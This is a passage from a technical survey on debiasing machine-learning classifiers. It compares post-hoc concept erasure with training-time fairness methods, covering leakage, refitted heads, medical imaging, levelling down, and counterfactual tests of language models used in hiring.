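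Practical constraints may determine the choice of method before accuracy is considered. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that a company using a vendor's model often sees only its predictions, which rules out both retraining and concept erasure. *FRAPPE* (2023) notes that earlier methods for correcting a model's outputs required each person's group at decision time, which is often unavailable. Training-time methods usually avoid that requirement, but the model must be retrained whenever the fairness definition or the desired trade-off changes.

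### The same correction during and after training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, offer an unusually direct comparison, because they derive a training-time method and an output correction from the same formula. For demographic parity, the best fair classifier picks the class i with the highest adjusted score:

P(i | x) + Σₐ λᵢ,ₐ · [1 − P(a | x) / P(a)].

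Here P(i | x) is the model's probability for the class, P(a | x) is the probability that the person belongs to group a, and P(a) is that group's share of the population. The weights λ set the size of the correction. Suppose half the biographies are about women, and the surgeon class has λ = −0.05 for women and zero for men. The surgeon score then rises by 0.04 for a biography that is 90% likely to be about a woman and falls by 0.04 for one that is 10% likely to be.

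The output correction estimates these probabilities with separate models and then solves for λ. The training-time version alternates between training the network with different penalties for different errors and updating those penalties according to the remaining gaps. Neither version needs a person's group at decision time, but the output correction infers the group from the input and uses it, so changing a pronoun could still change the decision.

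In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods. They trained on Brazilian school-exam records and US income data until the gap in equalized odds fell below a set level, then applied the output correction. The results generally fell between those of the two methods alone, though the combination occasionally did slightly better than both.

They argue that this happens because training reduces bias in the representation, while the output correction doesn't. The experiment measured only accuracy and fairness, so it doesn't test that explanation. A simpler explanation is that both versions approximate the same optimal classifier, so once one gets close, the other has little left to correct.

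### Fairness without less leakage

None of these comparisons measures what the representation contains. Shen and colleagues measured both leakage and fairness for methods from both families, on the tweets and the biographies. Fairness is again 100 minus the condensed gap in true positive rates, and a neural network attacker measures leakage. Each cell gives the result for the tweets, then the biographies, averaged over five runs.

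| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 / 82.3 | 61.2 / 85.1 | 87.9 / 98.0 |
| INLP | 73.3 / 82.3 | 85.6 / 88.6 | 86.7 / 97.6 |
| Adversarial training | 75.6 / 81.9 | 90.4 / 90.6 | 78.8 / 88.6 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 / 82.2 | 90.6 / 89.5 | 88.4 / 98.0 |
| Penalty on loss gaps | 75.2 / 81.7 | 90.1 / 88.4 | 85.7 / 97.2 |
| Gate (receives the concept) | 76.2 / 83.7 | 90.1 / 90.4 | 100 / 100 |
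| Contrastive loss, whole batch | 75.8 / 82.1 | 88.1 / 84.3 | 54.2 / 76.3 |
| Contrastive loss, within labels | 74.1 / 81.8 | 84.1 / 85.2 | 80.1 / 84.9 |

INLP, the only post-hoc method here, improved fairness 84% as much as adversarial training did on the tweets and 64% as much on the biographies. Leakage barely changed, because INLP removes linear traces and the attacker was nonlinear. On the biographies, the contrastive loss over the whole batch had the lowest leakage but also the lowest fairness.

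Shen and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.072 between low leakage and fairness on the tweets, and −0.222 on the biographies. They sorted the methods into five groups, fitted a normal distribution to each group's runs, and drew 20,000 points from each distribution. The large number of points makes the estimates look more precise than they are, because they still depend on only eight methods.

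The relationship is still unclear without Gate, which could also distort the result because it deliberately combines full leakage with high fairness. Across the averages of the other seven methods in the table, the correlation is about 0.25 on the tweets and −0.50 on the biographies. With only seven points, neither can be distinguished from zero.

All of these methods worked on top of the same frozen text encoders. A fair comparison requires a shared base model, but because the encoders were frozen, the comparison doesn't test what the training-time methods could achieve by retraining the language model.

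### Why another study found the opposite

Machado de Freitas and Geiger (2022), in *FUNCK*, found that leakage and discrimination rise together. They trained encoders with a family of objectives known as information funnels and bottlenecks. Their own version minimises

I(concept; z) − γ · I(input; z | concept) − β · I(task label; z | concept),

where z is the representation and I measures shared information. The first term penalises leakage. The other two reward the encoder for keeping information about the input and the task label that the concept doesn't already provide.

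One study trained over 6,000 models on four tabular datasets, such as census records and credit histories. It froze the encoders and fitted new logistic regressions and random forests to predict either the task label or the concept. It measured discrimination as the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Across the models, representations that leaked more information about the concept led to more discrimination.

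The results differ from those of Shen and colleagues partly because Machado de Freitas and Geiger fitted the new classifiers with no fairness objective. Removing information from the representation was therefore the main way to make these classifiers fairer. In the experiment on tweets and biographies, methods such as FairBatch and Gate could make the predictions fairer without removing any information.

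The fairness measures also differ. Low leakage to a strong enough attacker limits the gap in selection rates between groups, but their true positive rates can still differ.

Results for Obliviator, the nonlinear eraser, suggest that the choice of measure isn't the main explanation on the tweets. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* used DeepMoji vectors. At the 80% skew that Shen and colleagues also used, the two gaps started out almost equal, at 0.375 for selection rates and 0.382 for true positive rates. As erasure lowered the dialect probe's accuracy to 75% and then 65%, the gap in selection rates fell to 0.229 and then 0.020, and the gap in true positive rates also fell sharply. At 55% accuracy, the gap in selection rates rose to 0.067.

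As the researchers applied a single method more strongly, leakage and unfairness both fell over most of the range. This link disappears when the comparison mixes methods that achieve fairness in different ways. A developer can therefore use leakage as a rough guide to how strongly to apply one eraser, but not to choose between an eraser and FairBatch.

With 28 professions, the choice of measure matters more. On biographies encoded with BERT, Obliviator reduced the gap in true positive rates by 71% but the gap in selection rates by only 28%, from 0.0204 to 0.0147.

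Machado de Freitas and Geiger also found that how much a representation leaks depends on its purpose. Objectives aimed at a single task leaked least, because the encoder could discard everything irrelevant to that task. Objectives designed for privacy leaked more, because they also had to preserve the input for unknown later uses. Post-hoc erasers that serve many tasks have the same problem.

### Biased associations and unequal service

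Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that a language model's biased associations, such as linking "nurse" with women, have no necessary connection to whether it works equally well for men and women. Developers often try to reduce these associations and expect equal performance to follow, but the paper found no correlation between standard measures of association bias and fairness across widely used language models.

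They illustrate this with an imaginary country of northerners, southerners, easterners and westerners. Each group uses the name of one other group as an insult, and only southerners use "northern" this way. A sentiment classifier learns that "northern" is negative, which looks like bias against northerners. If a developer removes the association, the classifier gets worse at understanding southerners and no better at understanding northerners, who never use the word. Removing the association would help northerners only if they used the word differently from everyone else.

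### Refitting only the head

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a new head on an ordinary encoder roughly matched Group DRO on three of four tasks. That left open whether Group DRO also produces a better encoder. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by fitting new heads on both kinds of encoder, using held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs.

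| Encoder | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Group DRO led by almost 22 points with the original heads, but its lead disappeared with new ones. Across the study's six datasets, which included satellite images, chest X-rays and two text tasks, no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after refitting. Refitting generally didn't improve the best Group DRO models, which suggests that their heads were already nearly the best for their features.

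The tuning in this experiment favoured Group DRO, because Izmailov and colleagues searched for its best settings on each dataset but did not tune ordinary training for worst-group accuracy. The new heads had a different advantage, since they learned from held-out data that Group DRO used only to choose settings.

The bird photographs are an easy test for a frozen encoder. A ResNet-50 trained only on a general collection of images reached 88.2% with a new head, and training it on the birds raised this to 92.9%. Training the encoder on the task made a bigger difference on the other image datasets.

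A new head can only use features that the encoder has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this limit using images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. In training, the digit always predicted the label, so the networks relied on it completely and got 0% accuracy in the worst group. A new head could still identify the harder object accurately when it was another digit or a piece of clothing. It failed when the object was a car or a truck, but succeeded once the digit was wrong for as few as 1% of the training images. Training-time debiasing can help most when the shortcut always predicts the label and is much easier to learn than the real task.

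### Skin lesions with coloured patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, questioned whether a new head is enough for medical images. Their classifier separates cancerous from harmless skin lesions. In the training data, nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch on the skin beside them and none of the cancerous ones did, so a patch always indicated a harmless lesion.

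| Group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Harmless, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Cancerous, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancerous, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The new head found many more cancers but misclassified far more harmless lesions without patches. With the two groups without patches weighted equally, accuracy on them rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Most of the change in these groups was a shift towards classifying lesions as cancerous, and lowering the threshold on the original score might have had much the same effect.

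The large gain for cancerous lesions with patches is hard to interpret. No such images existed, so the researchers pasted patches onto 60 cancerous images to refit the head and onto 479 to test it, and the new head might have learned to recognise the pasting.

Le and colleagues also examined what individual neurons responded to. Some responded only to the lesion, and others only to the patch or the background. A third type responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The new head gave zero weight to about 96% of the neurons but kept some of these mixed ones. A linear head can't separate the two signals within a single neuron, so it keeps or drops both, unless other neurons cancel out the patch.

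This is evidence that refitting leaves some dependence on the patch, although Le and colleagues acknowledge that the heat maps can be unreliable. They did not train a network with Group DRO or an adversary on the same images, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining the encoder would have worked better. On chest X-rays, Izmailov and colleagues found that a new head often brought little improvement, and they think the original head already weighted the features correctly.

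### Removing features and retraining

Concept bottleneck models make the effect of a retrained head easier to see. They score an image on a list of named features, such as "a stove" or "a necktie", and a single linear layer turns those scores into a prediction. (Their designers call these features "concepts", but here the concept to ignore is gender.) A developer can read the list and delete any features that seem to indicate gender.

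Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, tested deleting gendered features on 20,792 photographs of people doing one of 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling. They used a language model to pick out the 46 most gendered features, deleted them and retrained the linear layer, but the model became no fairer. They suspect that the new layer recovered gender from small signals spread across the remaining features, most of which had names unrelated to gender.

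Keeping the old layer and setting the deleted features to zero reduced bias only slightly. The measure was bias amplification, which compares how well gender can be guessed from the model's answers with how well it can be guessed from the true labels, after adding random errors to make the labels as inaccurate as the model. Zeroing the 46 features lowered bias amplification by 0.3 points, and zeroing 50 features chosen by a gender classifier lowered it by 0.5, with accuracy falling by about 0.6 points.

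The pattern resembles LEACE on the biographies, where retraining the head brought back much of the gender gap. Adversarial training, which penalised the linear layer for answers that revealed gender, did better:

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification | Accuracy with adversary | Bias amplification with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on image vectors | 44.1% | 8.7% | 42.8% | 7.2% |
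| Named features, sparse weights | 41.5% | 8.2% | 40.1% | 6.9% |
| Named features, largest scores only | 43.4% | 7.8% | 42.7% | 6.3% |

The last model keeps only the highest feature scores for each image and sets the rest to zero, which removes many of the small signals. This filter requires no gender labels. Adding the adversary reduced bias further, and the combination did better than either method alone, unlike in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The filter limits what the layer receives, while the adversary changes how the layer uses what remains.

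Adversarial training updated only the final layer, on top of a frozen image encoder. The comparison therefore supports using a fairness objective over simple deletion, but it doesn't show whether retraining the encoder helps.

### Comparisons that retrain a language model

Frozen encoders are also common in newer work on the biographies. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) compares INLP with an ensemble of adversaries on fixed BERT vectors. *FairNVT* (2026) keeps BERT frozen and compares its own method with adversarial, contrastive and projection baselines.

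The best evidence from fully trained language models comes from the two text tasks in the work on refitted heads. Group DRO slightly outperformed a refitted head on one task and matched it on the other. Obliviator left less leakage than two methods that retrain the language model.

Post-hoc methods have also improved since Shen and colleagues tested INLP, which left gender almost fully recoverable. On frozen BERT vectors, the autoencoder in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* brings a gender probe's accuracy close to chance and keeps most of the profession accuracy. INLP therefore no longer represents post-hoc methods well when the goal is low leakage.

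*MUtE* (2026) comes closer to a matched test because it uses one tool both to erase gender from a representation and to generate a counterfactual, the representation that the same biography might have had with the other gender. The researchers built a training set of 50,000 original examples and 50,000 counterfactual ones. Classifiers trained on the erased representations were substantially fairer than those trained on the originals.

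The same work covers a case in which no biography has both a gender label and a profession label. The researchers fit the tool on the biographies with gender labels, then use it to create counterfactuals for those with profession labels. Most training-time methods can't use data split this way.

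## When does debiasing help or hurt accuracy on new data?

Researchers usually measure accuracy on a random split, training on part of a dataset and testing on the rest. The test set has the same biases as the training set, so a classifier can gain accuracy by using the concept. Debiasing can raise accuracy on data without those biases, but whether it does depends on where the bias came from and how clearly the input reveals the concept.

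Suppose a clinic sees 100 men and 100 women, and 20 of each have a disease. The records wrongly list 12 of the 20 sick women as healthy. One classifier ignores sex and diagnoses every sick person, while another diagnoses every sick man but no women.

| Classifier | Accuracy according to the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every sick person | 94% | 100% |
| Recognises only sick men | 96% | 90% |

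A random split of these records favours the second classifier. A larger sample from the same clinic wouldn't help, because its records would contain the same errors.

The comparison by Shen and colleagues shows how much the effect on accuracy depends on the test data. On the tweets, with skewed training data and balanced test data, every alternative was more accurate than ordinary training. On the biographies, where the training and test sets came from the same collection, only Gate, which takes gender as an input, was more accurate than ordinary training.

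### Three sources of dataset bias

Jones and colleagues divide the features of an input into two parts. X_Z contains the features that the disease causes, such as a skin lesion, and X_A contains those that the concept causes, such as skin pigmentation. They call a dataset unbiased if X_A doesn't help to predict the recorded label Y once X_Z is known:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

This can fail in three basic ways.

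| Source of bias | What differs between groups | Example with chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the disease looks | Doctors diagnose women later, so their disease looks more advanced |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | A larger share of the men in the dataset are sick |
| Annotation | How the same condition is labelled | Women mostly attend a hospital with different diagnostic practices |

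You can't tell from the data alone which of these applies, or whether a classifier should ignore the difference. If women have fewer positive labels, the disease may be rarer in women, or doctors may be missing it. Both explanations can fit the same images and labels, but they call for different classifiers. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call this the "no fair lunch" problem. Every debiasing method and every fairness measure relies on assumptions about what caused the bias and which differences are unfair.

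### Why debiasing can't help on matched data

Jones and colleagues define two goals for a debiased representation, using I for shared information. It is effective if it contains no information about the concept A in the training data, while the representation from ordinary training does:

I(A; R_ordinary) > I(A; R_debiased) = 0.

It is harmless if, in the test data, it contains as much information about the label as the whole input X:

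I(Y; R_debiased) = I(Y; X).

They prove that no representation can be both if the training and test data have the same distribution:

1. Assume that ordinary training keeps only the features needed to predict the label. If its representation contains information about the concept, X_A must help to predict the label, so the training data are biased.
2. A representation that is independent of the concept can use only X_Z. If it is also harmless, X_A adds nothing in the test data, so the test data are unbiased.
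3. Data with a single distribution can't be both biased and unbiased.

Step 2 is not always true. In the digit example from the discussion of adversarial training, one classifier became independent of colour by reversing some of its answers according to colour. But the conclusion does not depend on step 2. A harmless representation is enough to calculate the best possible estimate of the label's probability. If the representation is also independent of the concept, so is that estimate. An ordinary model that kept only the estimate would then contain no information about the concept, so debiasing would have nothing to remove.

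The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss in accuracy, although Zhao and Gordon bound it for groups with different base rates. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so with a small training set, debiasing could still raise accuracy on new data by reducing overfitting.

### What 660 training runs found

Jones and colleagues tested these ideas on five medical datasets, each paired with one or more concepts, for a total of 11 combinations. The table shows how well a separate classifier could predict each concept from the images, measured by AUROC. They call this subgroup separability.

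| Dataset | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (eye images) | 0.64 | 0.81 | – |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.72 | 0.80 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | – | – | 0.89 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MIMIC (chest X-rays) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

They treated the original datasets as unbiased and made three biased versions of each by changing half of the positive cases in one group. They blurred the images for presentation bias, deleted the cases for prevalence bias, and relabelled them as negative for annotation bias. On every version, they compared ordinary training with two methods that hide the concept, one across all the data and the other within each task label. They repeated each combination five times, for a total of 11 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 660 runs.

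When the training and test data both came from the unaltered dataset, hiding the concept never clearly improved accuracy for either group and sometimes reduced it. When the training data was biased and the test data was unaltered, hiding the concept helped the disadvantaged group only under presentation bias with high separability. It brought little benefit under the other two kinds of bias. Where separability was low, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups.

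Averaged over the three kinds of bias, the first method helped more when separability was higher. Kendall's correlation between separability and benefit, which compares how the two rank the combinations, was 0.600 for the unaltered group and 0.564 for the disadvantaged group. The 11 combinations form 55 pairs, and a correlation of 0.600 means that the combination with higher separability also benefited more in 44 of them. For the method that works within task labels, the correlations were 0.673 and 0.600.

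The role of separability is less certain than these figures suggest, because the six combinations with the highest separability all involve chest X-rays. Something else about those datasets could explain part of the pattern. The artificial biases are also simpler than real ones, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why separability matters

A model can apply different rules to men and women only if the input reveals their sex. Its best estimate is an average of the estimates for each group, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to that group:

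P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) · P(a | x).

Suppose an image indicates a 60% chance of disease, but the training records miss a quarter of the sick women, so the recorded rate is 60% for men and 45% for women. If the image clearly shows that the patient is a woman, the model estimates 45% and, with a 50% threshold, misses her disease. If the image contains no information about sex and the groups are equally large, the model estimates 52.5% for everyone and diagnoses her, because the correct labels for men partly compensate for the wrong labels for women.

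Jones and Glocker report an experiment that fits this account. They relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative, trained models on the altered data, and tested them on correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination with separability below 0.9. Above that level, it tended to fall more for the mislabelled group as separability rose.

Debiasing therefore has little to correct when separability is low. But high separability doesn't guarantee that debiasing works, because hiding the concept did little against annotation bias even in chest X-rays. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that outline parts of a face. At the most extreme level of label bias, adversarial training and matching the groups' features each left a gap of about 12% between groups in how well the outlines overlapped the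 correct ones, roughly the same as ordinary training. Comparing the outlines with clean labels showed the bias much more clearly, but clean labels are often unavailable.

### Does this apply to post-hoc removal?

Jones and colleagues tested only training-time methods, but much of their theoretical argument also applies to post-hoc removal. An edited representation g(h(x)) is still a function of the input, so it can't contain more information about the label than the input does. Linear erasers such as LEACE don't make a representation fully independent of the concept, but a simpler argument applies to them. Any linear head on the edited vectors is equivalent to a linear head on the original ones, so on matched data the best linear head for the original vectors is at least as accurate as the best one for the edited vectors.

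The assumption in step 1 is much less plausible for a frozen encoder, which often contains information that its head doesn't use. Suppose a representation has one number for profession and another for gender, and the two are unrelated in the data. Deleting the gender number then hides gender from later users, and it neither raises nor lowers accuracy in predicting profession.

The experimental gains may not carry over to post-hoc removal, which can only use features the encoder has already learned. Under presentation bias, retraining can lead the encoder to learn signs of disease that it did not learn in ordinary training. The losses at low separability probably do carry over, because a probe relies more on correlated task features when the concept is hard to detect, and INLP then deletes those features.

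There is little direct evidence. INLP and adversarial training both beat ordinary training on the balanced tweets, which suggests that both families can help when the bias disappears. However, the text encoders were frozen in both cases.

### Reusing an edited encoder on a new population

Post-hoc removal is attractive partly because one edited encoder can serve many tasks. But Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity on every population.

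If a classifier that uses the representation doesn't give everyone the same answer, it must accept some people in one group and reject some in the other. In a population made up only of these people, it selects 100% of one group and none of the other. So only a representation that gives everyone the same value avoids this.

Real populations are rarely so extreme, but smaller changes also matter. Suppose a developer edits loan applicants' representations so that 40% of men and 40% of women have a high value on some feature. At another branch, 40% of male applicants and 25% of female applicants have a high value. A classifier that selects applicants with a high value would select men there at a rate 15 percentage points higher than women, although neither the encoder nor the edit has changed.

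Equalized odds has a similar problem even when the population stays the same. Suppose a representation allows perfect classifiers for two tasks, recognising surgeons and recognising nurses. Among people who aren't surgeons, a larger share of women than men are nurses. If someone uses the nurse classifier to select "surgeons", its false positive rate is higher for women. The representation therefore can't guarantee equalized odds for every classifier built on it. Lechner and colleagues prove this for two different tasks when the groups' base rates differ in at least one of them. (Two labels that are exact opposites are an exception.)

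They also prove that two sets of features can each rule out unfair classifiers and still allow a completely unfair one when combined. For example, it may be impossible to predict gender from a number in the edited representation alone, but possible to predict it perfectly from that number and another column of data that a later user adds. Testing only the representation would not detect this.

These theorems concern guarantees against every possible user or population. They don't rule out a fair classifier for a known task and population, and they don't rule out counterfactual invariance. A classifier that doesn't respond to changes in gender keeps that property wherever it is used, but its selection rates may differ between groups in a new population. A developer who promises demographic parity therefore needs data from each new population to check the edit and, if necessary, refit it.

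### Levelling down

A gap between groups can close because the classifier gets better for one group or because it gets worse for the other. Levelling down means closing the gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Sometimes both groups lose. In this invented example, a classifier looks for a disease in 1,000 sick men and 1,000 sick women:

| | Sick men found | Sick women found | Gap | Cases missed |
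|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 300 |
| After debiasing | 78% | 76% | 2 points | 460 |

By the standard of equal opportunity this is a large improvement, but the classifier misses 160 more sick people, including 40 more women.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found this pattern with many fairness methods for image classifiers. When they strengthened a penalty for unequal true positive rates on celebrity photographs, the gap between men and women shrank, but accuracy fell even in the worst-served group.

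Each group's error on new data has three sources: label noise, a model too simple to fit the data, and a model that fits its training data but fails on new cases. For a large network, the gap between groups on new data comes mostly from the third source, which a fairness penalty based only on training data can't measure. The penalty can still close the gap by making the model worse for everyone, since a classifier that guesses at random has the same error rate for every group.

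Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy in the worst-served group. The lowest true positive rate is a poor substitute because a classifier that always predicts "yes" scores 100% on it. Of the methods they tested, only generating extra training images for whichever group the model served worst improved accuracy for the disadvantaged groups.

Post-hoc methods can also lower accuracy for some groups without raising it for others. Using thresholds to equalise error rates may require randomising decisions for the group the model predicts better. In the chest-tube study, LEACE made a linear head worse at detecting pneumothorax whether or not a tube was present.

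Debiasing doesn't always cause levelling down. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods on tabular data and found that one group gained what another lost. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that randomly altering the training images often improved both fairness and accuracy. A well-tuned ordinary model also matched or beat many specialised methods, although the benchmark selected the ordinary and debiased models by different rules.

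Whether levelling down is acceptable depends on what the classifier is used to distribute. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), object to defining fairness simply as reducing gaps between groups with as little loss of accuracy as possible. For medical imaging, *OxEnsemble* (2025) recommends setting a minimum level of performance for the worst-served group instead. In the example above, the original classifier would meet a requirement to find at least 80% of sick people in each group, but the debiased one would not.

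The same problem appears in Meta's deployed ad delivery system, which adjusts bids for advertisements rather than editing a representation. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta began adjusting who sees housing advertisements so that the mix of viewers by race and gender matches the eligible audience more closely. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements with and without the adjustment. It reduced racial imbalance, but the advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget. In four of six comparisons for a hair-product advertisement expected to reach mostly Black women, both groups saw less of it. The campaigns were small, with budgets of $20 each.

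### Fairness at another hospital

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and records, so a model that is fair at one may not be fair at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five datasets from elsewhere. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in how often a model missed disease.

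Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer as reliably. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, five had a negative correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere, and three had only a weak positive one. In a separate test, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford declared sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

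Removing demographic information still seemed to help. When Yang and colleagues used only Boston data to choose among models, the models whose representations revealed least about the patient's group had smaller gaps at new sites than those with the smallest gaps in Boston. Of the six training methods, adversarial training had the smallest average gap at the new sites. They considered only models whose overall performance was close to the best ordinary model's, which limits how far levelling down could explain the result. But they calculated their extremely small p-values from 1,000 resamples of only 42 test settings, so the evidence is weaker than those values suggest.

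This result conflicts with Jones and colleagues' findings less than it seems to. They also found that hiding the concept could help on new data when separability is high, as it is for chest X-rays. The two studies also measured different things, since gaps between groups can shrink without any group's accuracy improving.

A model's fairness at a new hospital needs to be tested separately from its accuracy. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* reports that, for models predicting deaths in US intensive care units, fairness and accuracy varied differently between hospitals. Retraining on new data may not remove disparities. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, retraining a model of prolonged opioid use improved its overall performance, but disparities remained for Hispanic patients and those with severe additional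 illnesses.

Few medical studies collect the data needed to detect such failures. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that classify fetal ultrasound images. Only 27 tested the model at a centre that had not supplied training data, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven compared performance across groups of mothers, and none reported a debiasing method validated in a prospective study.

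## Which tests tell an invariant classifier from a superficially debiased one?

An invariant classifier gives the same answer when only the concept changes. Most useful tests therefore change something, such as the input, the mix of test cases or the classifier's head, and check what the classifier does.

| Test | What the tester needs | What a pass rules out | How a classifier that uses the concept can still pass |
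|---|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs | A credible way to edit the concept | Answers that depend on the edited cue, for inputs like those tested | It uses a cue that the edit leaves alone |
| Uncorrelated test set, scored by worst group | Task and concept labels, and enough cases in every combination | Use of the concept that causes many errors in one group | Its use of the concept causes no errors on these cases |
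| Reversed correlation | The same | Accuracy that relies on the training correlation | The same |
| Retrained head | The representations and biased training data | A new head of this type bringing the bias back | The old head uses the concept in a way the new one doesn't |
| Planted concept | The ability to train new models | A debiasing method that fails even on a simple, known cue | The real concept is subtler than the planted one |
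| Explanation map | A concept with a known place in the image | Heavy weight on that place, according to the map | The map misses what the classifier uses |

### Changing the concept in the input

A paired-input test compares the classifier's answers to two inputs that differ only in the concept. It needs no task labels or access to the model's internals. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used it on 14 language models acting as recruiters. It tested each model on 24,024 paired job postings, with candidates who had the same education, work history and age but different names. The model answered "yes" or "no" to advancing each candidate to a phone screen. Only one model favoured names associated with White people, and it also favoured male names.

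The tester should count the pairs with different answers, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out and leave selection rates equal. A small test can still miss rare changes. If no answer changes in 230 pairs, the true rate of change could still be as high as 1.3%, at 95% confidence.

A model that passes a bias test with simple prompts can fail with more realistic ones. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models pairs of résumés and instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models treated the two résumés in each pair almost equally. When the prompts included details such as the company's name, a description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning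 did not reveal the bias.

Karvonen and Marks then applied a form of post-hoc removal, moving the representation at each layer to the midpoint between the group averages along the race and gender directions. This brought every gap below 2.5%, even though they found the directions using a separate, synthetic dataset.

### Why valid pairs are hard to make

Editing a name tests only how a model responds to the name. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of five models in a Japanese setting, removing the name eliminated nearly all of the advantage for women, while telling the models to ignore gender did not. Anonymising works less well when other details also reveal the group. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory), and the models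 still showed a racial gap. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges also differ in prestige. Their best evidence that race mattered is that removing the race directions shrank the gap.

Images are harder to edit than names. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to change the apparent sex of people in photographs, and kept only the results that at least three of five human annotators judged correct. This left 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and 144 of 632 from LFW, another face dataset. The generator tended to remove makeup when it made a face look male. The researchers decided not to reject pairs for this, so a classifier that responds to makeup could fail the test even if it uses no other sign of sex.

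*Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that editing only the relevant parts of an image gives bias estimates closer to those from real photographs. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested the effect of poor counterfactual pairs on 1,000 classifiers, using synthetic data for which the correct counterfactual was known. The paired test worked less well with generators that did not cleanly separate the concept from everything else.

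A control helps distinguish a classifier's response to the concept from its response to editing in general. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that detect effusion, or fluid around the lungs. The concept was the view, meaning whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. They built ten training sets in which the view predicted effusion more and more strongly, trained a classifier on each, and then used a generator to change the view in the test images.

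The share of answers that changed rose from 11% with the weakest link to 47% with the strongest. When the researchers flipped, shifted or recoloured the images without changing the view, the share stayed flat. The AUROC on real X-rays declined gradually but stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, and it would not have revealed the cause. The starting rate of 11% may partly reflect real dependence on the view, because even in the first training set effusion appeared in 17.9% of images with one view and 9.9% of those with the other.

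If a developer also trains on generated pairs, the classifier may learn to fit one generator's edits. Xing and colleagues therefore used different versions of their generator for training and testing, although related versions may share flaws. When the link was strongest, training on pairs reduced the share of changed answers from 59% to 12%, while repeating the rare cases reduced it only to 47%.

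When no edit is credible, a tester can compare decisions for similar real people with and without the protected attribute, but must still decide which similarities matter. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) builds on this approach.

### When the pairs match but the groups don't

A classifier can pass the paired test and still have very different error rates for men and women. Jung and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs. One method, counterfactual pairing, penalises differences between the model's representations of the original and edited photographs. The last column shows how often the classifier's answer changed when the researchers edited only hair length.

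| Training | Answers that change with sex | Gap in equalized odds | Answers that change with hair length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |

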